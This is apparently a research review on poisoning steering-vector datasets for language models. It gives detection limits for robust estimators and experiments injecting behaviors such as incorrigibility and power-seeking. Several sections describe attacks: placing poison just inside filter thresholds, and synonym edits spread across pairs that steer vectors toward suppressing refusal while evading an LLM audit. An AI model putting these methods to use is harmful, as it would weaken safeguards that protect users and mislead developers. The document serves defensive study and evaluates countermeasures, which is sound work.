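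For 800 examples, √(d/n) is 2.26, so a cluster must add at least this much variance to be visible. With ε = 0.1, a cluster adds this much at a distance of 5.0, where it shifts the mean by 0.50. A cluster at 3.3 would just reach an added-variance limit of 1 with ample data, but with 800 examples the top variance stays at about 10.6, the same as without the cluster. The defender would need more than 4,096 examples to detect it.

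A practical filter has to leave some margin above the edge of the noise, which gives the attacker more room. At n = 800, Anderson and Phillips's formula gives a threshold of 13.1. A visible spike also appears larger than it is. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) has an example with a true variance of 2.5 and a considerably larger measured one. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026), which applies the same theory to finance, gives the formula for the measured value:

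measured variance = ℓ (1 + q/(ℓ−1))

where ℓ is the true variance in the spike's direction and q = d/n. For the measured variance to reach 13.1, ℓ must be about 7.1, so the cluster can add a variance of 6.1 without triggering the filter. It can then lie 8.2 standard deviations out and shift the mean by 0.82. These formulas are exact only in the limit of large n and d, and they apply to tests based on the top eigenvalue. Some other test might detect a smaller cluster.

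A hidden shift of 0.82 adds little to the total error, but it is 23 times as large as the sampling error in the direction the attacker has chosen. Even if all 800 points were clean, their mean would be about √(d/n) = 2.26 away from the true one. Adding the hidden shift at right angles raises the total error only to 2.41, so the shift would barely change the score on a benchmark that reports total error. But the sampling error is spread over 4,096 directions, with only about 1/√800 = 0.035 in any particular one.

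Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, derive how the error of the best possible method depends on both sampling and corruption. Apart from constant factors, its squared error is the larger of two terms:

d/[n(1−2ε)] and ε² log[e/(1−2ε)]

The first term is the sampling error. They show that an attacker who corrupts k of n points can make the problem about as hard as one with n − 2k clean points, so 800 examples with 80 corrupted are worth about 640 clean ones. The second term is the error from corruption, which remains even with unlimited data. For 800 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the square roots of the two terms are about 2.5 and 0.11. More data would therefore greatly reduce the total error, and would also help the filter find smaller clusters.

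### A limit for every method

No method can remove all the error, even with unlimited data and computing power. Suppose the clean mean along some direction is either 0 or 0.28, and the defender has to find out which. The attacker can add points on the upper side if the mean is 0, or on the lower side if it is 0.28, chosen so that both cases produce exactly the same distribution of data. Any method must then give the same estimate in both cases, and the best estimate is 0.14, which is wrong by 0.14 either way.

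The 0.28 figure comes from the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. According to *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), corruption at a rate of ε can make two distributions indistinguishable if this distance is at most ε/(1−ε), which is 0.111 for ε = 0.1. Two unit-variance Gaussians whose means are δ apart have a total variation distance of 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to 0.111 gives δ ≈ 0.28.

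The corrupted points in this construction are inliers. They lie on average 1.4 standard deviations from the clean mean along the chosen direction, and about one clean point in six lies at least that far out. The corrupted points can follow the clean distribution exactly in all other directions.

The dataset as a whole is not quite normal, though. Its variance in the chosen direction is about 1.12, so a defender with enough data who knew the clean variance was 1 could tell that something was wrong. But they could not tell whether the extra points were on the upper or lower side, so they would not know which way to correct the mean.

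An attacker who can also delete clean points, the more powerful adversary in Peng and Neykov's analysis, can remove even this trace. By moving 10% of the points from one side to the other, they can turn clean data with a mean of 0 into data that follow a perfect Gaussian with a mean of 0.25. No test on the data alone could detect the change, and an error of about 0.25 is unavoidable.

These limits do not grow with the dimension, and fast algorithms come close to them. When the attacker can only add points, the error of the method in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* is at most about √2 times the smallest possible error.

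Both limits depend on the clean data being Gaussian. Diakonikolas and Kane show that if the defender knows only that the variance is bounded, the unavoidable error is proportional to √ε instead of ε. The error is larger because clean data may themselves contain a small, distant group. In a preference dataset, 5% of the pairs might lie off to one side because they are poisoned or because they deal with an unusual subject, and the defender could not tell which from their positions alone. The limits also assume that most pairs are untouched, so they do not cover an attacker who edits every pair slightly.

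### Just inside the threshold

For a fixed number of corrupted pairs, the damage grows with distance until the filter removes them, and then drops to almost nothing. The most harmful position is therefore just inside the threshold. The table gives this position for a single cluster with ε = 0.1 and d = 4,096. In the last row, the corrupted points are spread out, and the distance is an average over them.

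| Defence | Most harmful distance | Shift of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | As far as possible | Unlimited |
| Distance pruning | 64 | 6.4 |
| Spectral filter, 800 examples | 8.2 | 0.82 |
| Spectral filter, ample data, added variance up to 1 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| Best possible method, ample data | 1.4 | 0.14 |

The gap between the last two rows comes partly from the choice of threshold, but a filter that examines one direction at a time cannot fully close it. Some clean points lie far out in any direction, so a group of corrupted points stands out only where the fraction of clean points is much smaller than ε. For a Gaussian, this happens at a distance of √log(1/ε), up to a constant factor. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (2024) explains that a standard filter can stop while all the corrupted points are still at this distance, which leaves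 an error proportional to ε√log(1/ε).

*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* overcomes this barrier by examining several directions together. A clean point may well be far out in one direction, but it is unlikely to be far out in many perpendicular directions at once. The algorithm can therefore remove the influence of the corrupted points in all but a small number of directions, where a slower, more exact method is feasible.

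Placing poison just inside the threshold is also risky for the attacker, who needs to know the threshold and the spread of the clean data. If a cluster is slightly too far out, the filter may remove most of its points.

A hidden shift rotates the learned direction more when the clean direction, v, is shorter. If v has length 5, a perpendicular shift of 0.33 rotates the learned direction by 4°, and a shift of 0.82 rotates it by 9°. If v has length 2, because the trait separates the two responses less clearly, the same shifts rotate it by 9° and 22°.

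Label flips are also easier to hide when the trait is weak. A flip reverses a pair's difference, so the flipped pairs form a cluster twice the length of v away from the correctly labeled ones. If v has length 5, flipping 10% of the labels adds a variance of 9, enough to trigger the filter even with 800 examples. If v has length 2, the added variance is 1.4, which the filter can detect with ample data but not with 800 examples. In that case, the flipped pairs remain in the dataset and shorten the learned direction by 20%.

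## Experiments on corrupted steering datasets

The calculations above assume Gaussian data, but the activations of a real language model are not Gaussian. Anderson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how real steering vectors respond, having corrupted steering datasets in several ways and tested the resulting vectors. Corrupting 10–20% of the pairs mostly had little effect on steering. Above that level, the damage depended on what the corrupted pairs had in common. One robust mean estimator reversed most of the damage, but it could make matters worse when the corrupted pairs promoted a behavior similar to the intended one.

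### Six behaviors and three models

The experiments used three open models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). The six behaviors, taken from Anthropic's published multiple-choice tests, were coordination with other AIs, preference for immediate reward, power-seeking, survival instinct, incorrigibility and wealth-seeking. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026), a follow-up by much the same group, gives an example from the coordination test. The model is told that another company's developers plan to limit an AI because it is too powerful, and is asked whether it would disable their access to protect that AI. It must answer "Yes" or "No", and "Yes" shows the behavior.

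Anderson and colleagues steered towards incorrigibility instead of corrigibility because the models were already so corrigible that steering could add little.

Each behavior had 1,000 pairs, 800 for computing the steering vector and 200 for testing. The researchers corrupted up to 40% of the 800 and ran every condition three times, choosing different pairs to corrupt each time. They took the best layer for each model from earlier work. To set the steering strength, they tried values between −2 and 2 with the clean vector and kept the largest one at which the score was still rising.

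Anderson and colleagues' main score is the difference between two logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, averaged over the test questions. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) defines the difference for one question as the logit of the positive answer minus the logit of the negative one. At a difference of 0 the two answers are equally likely, and at 2 the positive answer is about seven times as likely.

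*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that vectors from clean data raised the average score but moved 29–43% of individual samples in the wrong direction. Poisoning could therefore change individual answers even if the average stays stable.

For each corrupted dataset, Anderson and colleagues compared three vectors: the ordinary difference of means over all the pairs, the same difference over only the clean pairs, and the robust estimator's vector. A real developer could not compute the second, but it shows what a perfect filter would achieve. They also measured each vector's cosine with the clean direction and its projected length, the size of its component along that direction.

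### Random text and label flips

Replacing even 40% of the pairs with strings of random characters had only a small effect on steering for most models and behaviors. The steering vector's cosine with the clean direction hardly changed, but its projected length shrank. Anderson and colleagues suggest that activations of random text don't concentrate in any direction, so they pull the positive and negative means towards each other without changing the direction between them.

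Label flips did more damage than random text. For most behaviors, steering became clearly weaker once more than 20% of the pairs had swapped labels. The angle again stayed almost the same, but the projected length fell much further.

The mixture formula accounts for this difference. The table gives the predicted component along the clean direction, as a fraction of the clean vector's length, and the rotation caused by an injected behavior. These values assume that the differences between random texts cancel out and that the injected behavior's vector is as long as the clean one.

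| Poisoning rate | Random text | Label flips | Opposed behavior (cosine −0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83, rotated 5° |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67, rotated 13° |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50, rotated 24° |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33, rotated 42° |

Flipping 20% of the labels shortens the steering vector as much as replacing 40% of the pairs with random text. In the experiments, steering still worked reasonably well at both levels. Flipping more than 20% of the labels shortened the vector more than random text did at any level tested.

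In a separate test, Anderson and colleagues placed corrupted points directly in activation space. The points made up 30% of the data and formed a cluster in a random direction, far enough out to turn the vector by a chosen angle. By the mixture formula, a 45° turn requires corrupted differences 2.3 times as long as the clean vector if they are at right angles to it. Steering became weaker as the angle grew, but the three runs varied widely, and for some behaviors a rotated vector scored higher on average. They conclude that steering works within a cone of directions around the clean one. The corrupted points were clearly outliers, but we can learn little from this test about what an attacker could do by editing text.

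### Injected behaviors

Replacing pairs with pairs for another behavior did the most damage. For each of the six behaviors, Anderson and colleagues tried replacement pairs from each of the other five. This method was the only text corruption that systematically rotated the vector.

The damage was clearest when the two behaviors were opposed. For example, corrupting the coordination dataset with incorrigibility pairs (cosine −0.67) or the incorrigibility dataset with power-seeking pairs (−0.57) weakened the intended behavior and strengthened the injected one. Ogasawara and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2, where the vector for corrigibility had a cosine of 0.81 with coordination and 0.75 with power-seeking. The behaviors' names are a poor guide to these cosines, since one might expect an AI that seeks power to resist being changed. The cosines describe the particular questions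 and answers in the datasets.

The last column of the table suggests why 10–20% corruption is tolerable even here. The vector rotates slowly at first because clean pairs still contribute most of it. Between 20% and 40%, the component along the clean direction halves and the perpendicular component doubles, so the angle more than triples.

However, "stronger" depends on the baseline. The clean coordination vector steers the model away from incorrigibility, and if the two vectors have the same length, the poisoned vector's cosine with incorrigibility stays negative until the poisoning rate reaches 40%. Up to that rate, the model could be more incorrigible than with the clean vector but no more incorrigible than without steering.

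Corrupting a dataset with pairs for a similar behavior had smaller and less consistent effects. The examples were power-seeking pairs in the coordination dataset (cosine 0.80) and wealth-seeking pairs in the power-seeking dataset (0.77). In several cases the corrupted vector steered the intended behavior better than the clean one. Anderson and colleagues suggest that pairs about related concepts may help the vector generalize. Their definitions of power-seeking and wealth-seeking overlap, since the first includes control over resources and the second includes material gain.

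Vector length might also explain some of the improvements. If the injected behavior's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the clean one and is more than 1.3 times as long, the injection increases the steering vector's projection onto the clean direction. With the steering strength fixed, that alone could raise the score.

These results limit the claim that inlier corruption does more damage than outlier corruption. Pairs for a similar behavior are closer to the clean pairs than pairs for an opposed behavior, but they often did less harm to the intended trait, as the mixture formula predicts for a plain average. Distance from the clean pairs is also not enough to predict the harm, since random text did the least harm even though a reader would easily recognize it as abnormal.

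Similar pairs still added a clear push towards the injected behavior. Anderson and colleagues point out that this may go unnoticed because the main trait still responds to steering. For instance, a developer who tested only wealth-seeking would have no reason to look for a change in power-seeking.

Some of this side effect occurs without poisoning. Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 2 with two clean vectors at once and measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the strength of the other trait's vector. For strongly correlated traits, the standard deviation averaged 1.51. For wealth-seeking and a preference for immediate reward, whose vectors are almost orthogonal, it was 0.57 or 0.32, depending on which trait they scored. A developer who finds that a wealth-seeking vector also increases power-seeking therefore can't conclude from this that someone tampered with the data.

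### Other scores and larger models

The logit score compares two prewritten answers, so it might not reflect what a model writes freely. Anderson and colleagues therefore removed the answer choices from 100 test questions and had a language model rate how strongly each response showed the behavior on a scale from 0 to 10, ignoring factual errors. These ratings broadly agreed with the logit scores but were noisier. The percentage of questions on which the model chose the positive answer was also noisier than the logit scores, partly because a small change in logits often leaves the choice the same.

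Corrupting the dataset had little effect on the steered models' scores on TinyMMLU, a 100-question test of general knowledge. A general benchmark would therefore be unlikely to reveal that the poisoned vectors had changed the models' behavior.

Most of the findings carried over from Llama to the two larger models, Mistral and OLMo 2. One exception was that injecting incorrigibility pairs into the coordination dataset weakened coordination in both models, much as it had in Llama, but did not raise their incorrigibility scores. The researchers think the range over which a vector can steer probably differs between models. Because of such exceptions, an attacker who tests poisoned pairs on one model cannot be sure of the same side effect in another. The three models are also close in size, so the experiments do not show what would happen in much larger ones.

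### The Lee–Valiant estimator

A steering vector is the difference between two means, so a developer can replace each mean with a robust estimate and leave everything else unchanged. The estimator that worked best for Anderson and colleagues comes from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. It has three steps:

1. Set aside a fraction γ of the points and compute a preliminary center from them. To do this, divide them into groups, average each group, and take the median of the group averages in every coordinate.
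2. Measure how far each point lies from this center and drop the t farthest points.
3. Add up the displacements of the remaining points from the center, excluding the points used in step 1. Divide the sum by the total number of points n and add the result to the center.

If κ is the preliminary center, the final estimate is

μ̂ = κ + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − κ), summed over the remaining points

The sum is divided by n, not by the number of remaining points, so each dropped point counts as if it lay at the center.

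Lee and Valiant designed this estimator for a problem without an attacker. Some distributions occasionally produce a genuine point very far from the rest, and a few such points can distort an average. Lee and Valiant prove that the estimator is almost as accurate as possible for such data, given enough independent samples. The constants are enormous, and they did not try to reduce them. For γ = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula for t gives about 3.7 million points to drop, but a steering dataset has only 800 pairs. In *All-Purpose Mean Estimation over R*, Lee et al. (2025) prove that a different Lee and Valiant estimator, which works on single numbers, withstands adversarial corruption.

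Anderson and Phillips made the method practical by using half the points for the center and setting t to the assumed number of corrupted points. In most of their tests, they gave the estimator the true poisoning rate. In practice, a developer would have to guess an upper limit, and a higher guess would discard more clean data. They also tried a simplified version that drops the farthest points and averages the rest.

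The two versions can give very different results. When half the points go into the preliminary center, the original formula gives that center at least half the weight in its result. But each group in step 1 contains roughly the same share of corrupted points, so the center shifts nearly as far as the plain mean, and the original formula can undo at most about half of the shift. The steering results are better than this, which suggests that they came from a version closer to the simplified one. Anderson and colleagues describe it as reducing the weight of points outside a central region according to their distance.

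On random text, the estimator's vector steered as well as the clean-only vector at poisoning rates up to 30%. With flipped labels, the estimator improved steering in every case and nearly matched the clean-only vector except at 40% poisoning, where it restored much of the vector's lost length but left its angle about the same. With opposed behaviors, it preserved the intended trait and removed most of the injected one. It reduced the effect of these injections in all three models.

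### Clean points on the wrong side of the cutoff

The estimator failed when power-seeking pairs corrupted the wealth-seeking dataset. Anderson and colleagues found that it treated clean activations as outliers and reduced their weight. The resulting vector was closer to the injected power-seeking direction than the plain difference of means was.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. The estimator works on the positive and negative responses separately, so consider one of these classes. Let D be the distance between the mean of the clean points and the mean of the injected ones, and let T₁ and T₂ be their total variances, summed over all directions. If the preliminary center has shifted as far as the plain mean, it lies εD from the clean mean and (1−ε)D from the injected mean. The average squared distances from the center are then

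clean points: T₁ + ε²D²

injected points: T₂ + (1−ε)²D²

Subtracting the first from the second gives

(1−2ε)D² + T₂ − T₁

If this is positive, the injected points are farther out on average, and the estimator mostly drops injected points. When D is large, the first term dominates. When D is small, the result depends on which set is more spread out, and if the injected points are more compact than the clean ones, the estimator mostly drops clean points.

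The first term also shrinks as the poisoning rate rises, from 0.8D² at 10% to 0.2D² at 40%. This fits the estimator's weaker performance at 40%, even on flipped labels. When labels are flipped, each class receives points from the other, so T₂ − T₁ has opposite signs in the two classes, and a difference in spread that helps the estimator among the positive responses hurts it among the negative ones.

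Anderson and colleagues compared clean and injected activations with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) introduced earlier, which is low when two sets are mixed together and equals D / √(T₁ + T₂) in this notation. They calculated it separately for positive activations, negative activations and the differences between them, and gave the results for each combination of behaviors. In terms of this ratio, injected points are farther out on average when

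(1−2ε) SNR² > (T₁ − T₂)/(T₁ + T₂)

At a poisoning rate of 30% and an SNR of 0.5, the clean points can have up to 22% more total variance than the injected ones before the order reverses. At an SNR of 0.2, a difference of just over 3% is enough to reverse it. Two sets of questions could plausibly differ by this much, for example if one covers a wider range of situations.

Two sets can be separable even when their SNR is low, because the denominator includes the variance in every direction. Suppose two sets have a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 directions and their means are 10 standard deviations apart. Their SNR is only 0.11, but a cut halfway between the means would separate almost all the points. An estimator that uses only distance from a center would have difficulty with these sets, but a spectral filter could find the direction in which they differ.

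The cosine between two behaviors affects D but doesn't determine it. Opposed behaviors tend to produce clusters that are farther apart than those of similar behaviors, which may be why the estimator did so well on opposed behaviors. The subjects of the questions also matter, because questions about money and questions about political influence could produce quite different activations even if their steering vectors are similar. The part of the activation that comes from the subject cancels when one subtracts the negative mean from the positive one, but it can help the estimator identify injected points within each class.

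With 800 pairs and a poisoning rate of 30%, there are 560 clean pairs and 240 injected ones. In the worst case, the estimator would drop 240 clean points from each class and no injected ones, raising the poisoning rate among the remaining points to 43%. If the clean and injected vectors had equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.77, the steering vector's rotation away from the clean direction would grow from 12° to 17°, and its cosine similarity with the injected behavior would rise from 0.88 to 0.92. A failed defence can therefore make the vector worse, but the similarity of the behaviors limits how much this harms the intended trait.

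Across similar behaviors, Anderson and colleagues report that the estimator usually reduced the injected behavior, which they consider the greater concern, but preserved the intended behavior less consistently.

### Estimators that found no outliers

The researchers also tried methods that had done well in earlier simulations by Anderson and Phillips. On steering data, most of them produced almost the same vector as the plain difference of means, which Anderson and colleagues call surprising. One of these methods was quantum entropy scoring, which had been the most reliable on Gaussian data.

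Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, developed this method for datasets in which corrupted points lie in several directions. A spectral filter examines one direction at a time. Quantum entropy scoring combines them in a single score:

score = (x − μ)ᵀ U (x − μ), where U = exp(aΣ) / Tr exp(aΣ)

Here μ is the mean of the data, Σ is the covariance matrix, and a controls how heavily the score weights directions with large variance. At a = 0, the score is proportional to the squared distance from the mean. As a becomes very large, only the direction with the largest variance counts. Values in between can give a high score to points that lie far out in any of several suspicious directions. The method then removes the points with the highest scores until the largest variance falls below a threshold.

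It often removed nothing from the steering data. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the clean data not being Gaussian and having more dimensions than examples. Dong and colleagues had likewise found that their scores work especially well when clean data spread about equally in all directions or can be rescaled to do so.

The scale of the activations is another possible reason. The threshold assumes clean data with a variance of about 1 in every direction. Activations with a much smaller variance could contain a distinct corrupted cluster without exceeding the threshold.

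Earlier tests on real data gave better results. Anderson and Phillips took 400 sentences in which "field" meant an area of land and replaced some with sentences in which it meant an area of study. They then estimated the average representation of the word in the first sense. A version of quantum entropy scoring adjusted for small datasets came close to the clean mean in all four language models they tested, and the simplified Lee–Valiant estimator did so in three. The scoring method needed a rule that stopped it once it had removed twice the assumed number of corrupted points. Without the rule, it kept discarding data and became much less accurate, whereas on steering pairs it often removed nothing.

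Anderson and colleagues repeated some experiments with 8,068 training pairs to see whether a lack of data explained the earlier results. They tested label flips and the injection of power-seeking pairs into the incorrigibility dataset. The results varied much less between runs, but corruption still did substantial damage and the Lee–Valiant estimator still removed only part of it.

More pairs at the same poisoning rate could hardly have helped the plain mean, since the mixture formula does not depend on the number of pairs. The comparison of distances that determines which points the Lee–Valiant estimator drops does not depend on it either. However, a larger dataset should help a filter that tests for unusual variance. For 4,096-dimensional activations, the adjusted threshold of Anderson and Phillips falls from 13.1 with 800 examples to 3.3 with 8,068. The rerun covered only some of the estimators,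 so it does not show how much each would gain.

The researchers also tried subtracting the two activations in each pair first and then estimating a robust mean of the differences, instead of estimating a robust mean for each class and subtracting one from the other. Both orders give the same vector with a plain average, but with robust estimators, subtracting first usually removed less of the corruption. This is possibly because subtraction cancels the subject of the question, which may be one of the clearest signs that a pair came from another dataset.

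It may also be possible to correct the vector without removing any examples. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a test on ten concepts in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The score of a vector based on averages fell from 0.565 with balanced topics to 0.306, and its cosine similarity with the dominant topic reached 0.85. A method that used the labeled examples to project out irrelevant variation scored 0.543 on the skewed data, and its vector's cosine similarity with the topic was 0.07. An injected behavior would probably be harder to remove this way because it differs between positive and negative examples just as the intended trait does, while a topic can appear in both.

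## Small edits spread across many pairs

The robust estimators described so far assume that most pairs are clean. An attacker can break this assumption by changing most of the pairs slightly, so that each one stays plausible but the small changes add up in the mean. Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, call such corruption "dense but local", in contrast to a small fraction of arbitrary outliers. It can also happen by accident, for example when a dataset's measurements come from slightly miscalibrated sensors.

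### Why a common shift survives averaging

Suppose that editing pair i changes the difference between its two activations by s + eᵢ. The shift s is the same for every pair, and eᵢ is random and independent with a mean of zero. The steering vector then moves by

v′ − v = s + (1/N) Σ eᵢ

Averaging over N pairs leaves the common part s unchanged, but the random terms eᵢ partly cancel, and the typical length of their average falls in proportion to 1/√N. If s and each eᵢ have length 0.5, the random part of the average has a length of about 0.11 with 20 pairs and 0.02 with 800, while the common part stays at 0.5. If v has length 1 and s is at right angles to it, the learned direction turns by about 27°.

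A larger dataset therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who edits all of it. The attacker is limited by how far a plausible edit can move a text's activation. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) points out that the mean cannot move further than the points move on average. A steering vector is the difference of two means, which can move in opposite directions, so the vector can move up to twice as far.

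Spreading a shift over more pairs also makes it harder to detect. The table shows four ways to move the mean by 0.5 standard deviations of the clean data. The last column uses the earlier formula for the variance that a shifted cluster adds, ε(1−ε)D².

| Pairs edited | Shift of each edited pair | Shift of the mean | Added variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
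| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With ample data, a spectral filter that tolerates an added variance of 1 would catch only the attack in the first row. The attack in the last row shifts every point equally, so it adds no variance for the filter to detect.

### Twenty pairs that weaken refusal

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this kind of corruption on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They built steering vectors for four harmless attributes: answering in Spanish, answering in French, writing in lowercase and using bold text. They used only 20 pairs for each of the eight combinations of model and attribute. Each pair contrasted two prompts instead of two responses. The positive prompt included an instruction, such as to write in lowercase, and the negative was the same prompt without it.

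The researchers designed the edits to turn each vector towards a direction that suppresses refusal. They estimated this direction, r, by subtracting the mean activation on 128 harmful prompts from the mean on 128 harmless ones. Adding r to a model's activations makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The edits changed an average of about 120 tokens across the 40 texts of a dataset, or 4–6% of the tokens open to editing. No text had more than five changes, so the edits must have reached at least 24 of the 40 texts. Most edits replaced a word with a near-synonym, such as "short" with "concise". A few were odder, such as replacing "recipe" with "receipt". The instructions that defined the attribute stayed the same.

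The clean vectors were almost at right angles to r, with cosines between −0.10 and 0.10. The edits raised the cosines to between 0.22 and 0.59. The researchers then steered each model with the clean and the poisoned vector at the same strength and gave it 100 harmful prompts. They counted an attack as successful if at least two of three judge models labeled the response harmful. The success rate was 20–55% with the poisoned vectors, 19 to 51 percentage points higher than with the clean ones.

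The vector's length was a weak sign of poisoning. In seven of the eight combinations, the poisoned vector was between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the clean one. In the eighth, bold text in Llama, it was 1.78 times as long, mainly because the clean vector was unusually short. Geometry explains why most of the changes were small. Adding a perpendicular component large enough to give the resulting vector a cosine of 0.22 to 0.59 with the new direction lengthens the vector by only 2–24%.

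The poisoned vectors also kept their advertised behavior. On harmless prompts, the share of responses with the intended attribute stayed within 7 percentage points of the clean vector's in six of the eight combinations, and rose by 8 and 11 points in the other two. A user who tested a "Spanish" vector on ordinary questions would get Spanish answers and have no reason to suspect poisoning. The lowercase vector for Gemma would have failed such a test even without poisoning, because the clean version worked on only 14% of prompts.

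The attack requires access to the model's weights, so it does not apply to models available only through an API. Aidakhmetov and colleagues did not test whether texts poisoned for one model also affect another, or whether an attacker could target something other than refusal. They also did not test larger datasets. At the same editing rate, 800 pairs would need about 4,800 changed tokens.

### Reading the texts one at a time

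A natural way to check for poisoning is to have a language model read every text. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag texts that seemed harmful or tampered with. It flagged all 128 harmful prompts used to estimate r, and none of the 128 harmless prompts or 320 clean steering texts. It flagged 17 of the 960 poisoned texts (1.8%).

Even these 17 texts mostly looked suspicious by accident. Eleven were versions of a single request to explain to a 10-year-old how a refrigerator works. The edits replaced "refrigerator" with words such as "bartender" or "harem", which look alarming next to a child's age. An attacker could run the same audit before releasing the dataset and redo the flagged texts.

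The audit missed the rest because the evidence is visible only across many texts. "Concise" is as ordinary a word as "short", and a small movement towards r is well within the normal variation between texts. The edits are unusual only because so many of them move texts in the same direction.

Suppose the clean pairs vary along r with a standard deviation of 1, and poisoning shifts every pair by 0.5. A test that checks one pair at a time and wrongly flags 5% of clean pairs would flag only 13% of the poisoned ones. The mean of 20 pairs varies much less, so a test of the mean with the same false-alarm rate would detect the shift 72% of the time. With 800 pairs, it would almost always detect the shift.

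This calculation assumes that the defender knows which direction to check. If they do not, the shift must be roughly d^(1/4) times larger to be detectable, or 8 times larger in 4,096 dimensions, according to *On the Geometry of Gaussian Mean Shift Detection* (Abdalla, Paouris and Vershynin, 2026). *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2022) shows that the number of examples needed to detect a shift of fixed size s grows as √d/s². In 4,096 dimensions, that is about 64 times as many as with a known direction, apart from constant factors.

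Both results also assume that the defender knows the clean mean, which developers usually do not. They may still know roughly what to expect along one direction. For instance, they have no obvious reason to expect a vector for bold text to point strongly towards suppressing refusal.

Methods that examine all the pairs together can find traits that no single pair reveals. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a technique from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* to select ordinary-looking preference pairs that together taught sycophancy or malice. They then searched for the system prompt that best accounted for the labels. For almost every model, at least one of three searches produced a prompt that described the hidden trait.

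### What a robust mean would probably do

Anderson and colleagues tested robust estimators on steering datasets in which at least 60% of the pairs were clean, so we can only infer how the estimators would handle small edits to most of the pairs.

If every point moves by exactly s, the plain mean, the geometric median, the spectral filter and the Lee–Valiant estimator should all move by s too. Any weights they give the points depend only on how the points compare with one another, which a common shift doesn't change. Real edits move some texts further than others, so a filter might remove a few of the most affected pairs, but it would have little chance of doing so with only 20 pairs. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest variance measured in any direction among 20 clean points would be about 234 when the true variance is 1, which would hide almost any cluster.

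Pittas and Pensia allow an attacker to move all the points, as long as the average movement along any direction is at most ρ, and also to replace a small fraction of them with arbitrary outliers. They prove that a large family of existing robust estimators still has an error of at most a constant times δ + ρ, where δ is the error that outliers and sampling would cause without the small shifts. No method can avoid an error of order ρ, because all the points may have moved by ρ in the same direction. For preference data, this means that a robust mean still helps against distant outliers but cannot undo a shift that all the pairs share.

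The closest experiment concerns fine-tuning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built datasets of short answers to everyday prompts, written by a model with a hidden liking for a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that openly referred to the target, but models trained on the rest still often named it as their favorite. Word-frequency filters and language-model judges caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers told the judges how the attack worked.

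They also tried SPECTRE, a filter that uses robust statistics to find suspicious examples. After filtering, GPT-4.1 Mini named the four targets in 36–82% of answers, compared with 36–78% after randomly removing a tenth of the data. Every example was poisoned, so the filter had no clean majority for comparison. This fits the inference about robust means, but it is only indirect evidence because the filter worked on sentence embeddings instead of the model's own activations, and fine-tuning does much more than compute an average.

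### Removing a protected direction

A defender who knows r can remove it from the finished vector without finding the poisoned texts:

v_def = v′ − (v′ · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The subtraction removes the component of v′ along r and leaves the rest unchanged. Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that this closed an average of 82% of the gap in attack success between the poisoned and the clean vectors. In three of the eight combinations, the success rate fell to the clean level or below.

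The defence did little damage because the clean vectors were already almost at right angles to r. Projection shortens a vector with a cosine of 0.10 by only 0.5%. The share of harmless prompts with the intended attribute changed by at most 9 percentage points. Removing a direction does much more damage when the wanted behavior overlaps with it, as in the earlier example of two behaviors with a cosine of 0.80.

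A defender could also reject any vector whose cosine with r exceeds a limit. The researchers tested this on the lowercase vector for Llama, which had the highest attack success. They repeated the attack with the cosine capped at 0.10, a limit that all the clean vectors would also meet. The success rate was 5.7%, compared with 55% for the original attack and 4.3% for the clean vector, so the capped attack kept only 3% of the original attack's gain over the clean vector. With a cap of 0.30, the vector reached a cosine of 0.21 and the attack kept 8% of that gain.

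These results may not carry over to the other seven combinations. The push towards r depends on the steering strength and the vector's length as well as the cosine. This test used a strength of 2, while the other combinations used 3 or 4. In one combination in the main experiments, a cosine of 0.22 was enough to raise attack success by at least 19 points. A defender who relies on a cosine limit should therefore limit the strength too.

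Both defenses require the defender to know which direction to protect. This is feasible for refusal because lists of harmful and harmless prompts are easy to obtain. But if the edits had turned the vector towards favoring a company or a political view, removing r would leave most of that change in place. The defender would need a separate set of examples for every behavior they wanted to protect.

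Refusal may involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that each control refusal. This could explain why removing r did not close the whole gap. It also means an attacker might be able to target a part of refusal that the defender's r does not cover, but Aidakhmetov and colleagues did not test this.

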